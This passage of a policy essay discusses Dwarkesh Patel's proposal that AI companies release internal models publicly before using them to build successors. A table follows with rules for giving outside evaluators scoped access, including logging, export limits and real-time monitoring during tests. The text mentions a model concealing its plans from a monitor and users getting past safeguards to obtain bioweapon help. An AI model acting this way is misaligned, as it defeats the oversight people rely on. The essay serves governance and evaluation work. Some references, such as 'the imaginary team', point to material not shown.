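In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026) wants companies to stop keeping their best models to themselves. Amodei had proposed a waiting period, at first 60 to 90 days, before a company could use a new model to help build a better one. Patel would also require the company to let the public use the model for at least 90 days before using it this way. Companies could still take time to add safeguards before release.

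Patel's proposal would let thousands of researchers repeat the imaginary team's tests. But most would see only the model's outputs, so they could not replace a team with access to activations and training records.

The main objection is that a determined user could get past the safeguards and obtain help with a biological weapon. Patel replies that a company with such weak safeguards has even less justification for using the model to build its successor. He compares this to deciding that a dog is too dangerous for the park and then leaving it at home with a baby. He also argues that the problems a company must solve before public release are a subset of those it must solve before letting the model build another model.

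That last claim is too strong. A perfectly obedient model could be safe with trusted staff and dangerous if a terrorist used it. Patel's argument works better for concealment, because a monitor that misses a model's plans is a problem in both settings. His argument also supports avoiding risky internal use more than it supports release, and a company could satisfy his rule by doing neither.

AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, was largely persuaded by Patel's proposal but doubted that a trouble-free period of public use would show that a model was safe for building successors. One reason for doubt is that Patel thinks it may be sensible for public models to refuse frontier AI research, so that foreign rivals can't use them for it. The public would then not be testing the use that worries him most. In June, Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whom Willison (2026) quotes,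 had suggested a version without that gap, in which the company with the top model would agree not to use it for frontier AI work and everyone else would have access to it. This version gives up Patel's protection against foreign rivals.

### Rules for project-scoped access

In this table, a rule has strong support if several separate cases agree or if its mechanism is easy to check. It has weak support if it is based mainly on simulations, loosely related experiments or expert judgment.

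| Rule | Evidence | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a question, and let the team request any record that bears on it | Manley's list for Groves, du Pont's questions to Chicago, and the facts missing from OpenAI's draft | Strong |
| Let the team talk to people who know how the company trained the model | Y-12's chemists did not know about neutrons in water, and outputs did not reveal OpenAI's grading error | Strong |
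| Keep the model on the company's servers, with logs, export limits and expiring accounts | People can use a hosted model without copying it, while Manning could copy cables in bulk | Strong for weights, weak for know-how |
| Limit what the model can reach during tests, and monitor it in real time | Incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI | Strong |
| Keep outside teams apart at first, then have them compare methods and data | Simulations and network experiments with mixed results, none of them about AI evaluators | Weak |
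| Publish conclusions with a description of what is missing, and set an expiry date for each redaction | Redwood Research's review, METR's redacted assessment, and the 1970 task force's advice on expiry dates | Weak |
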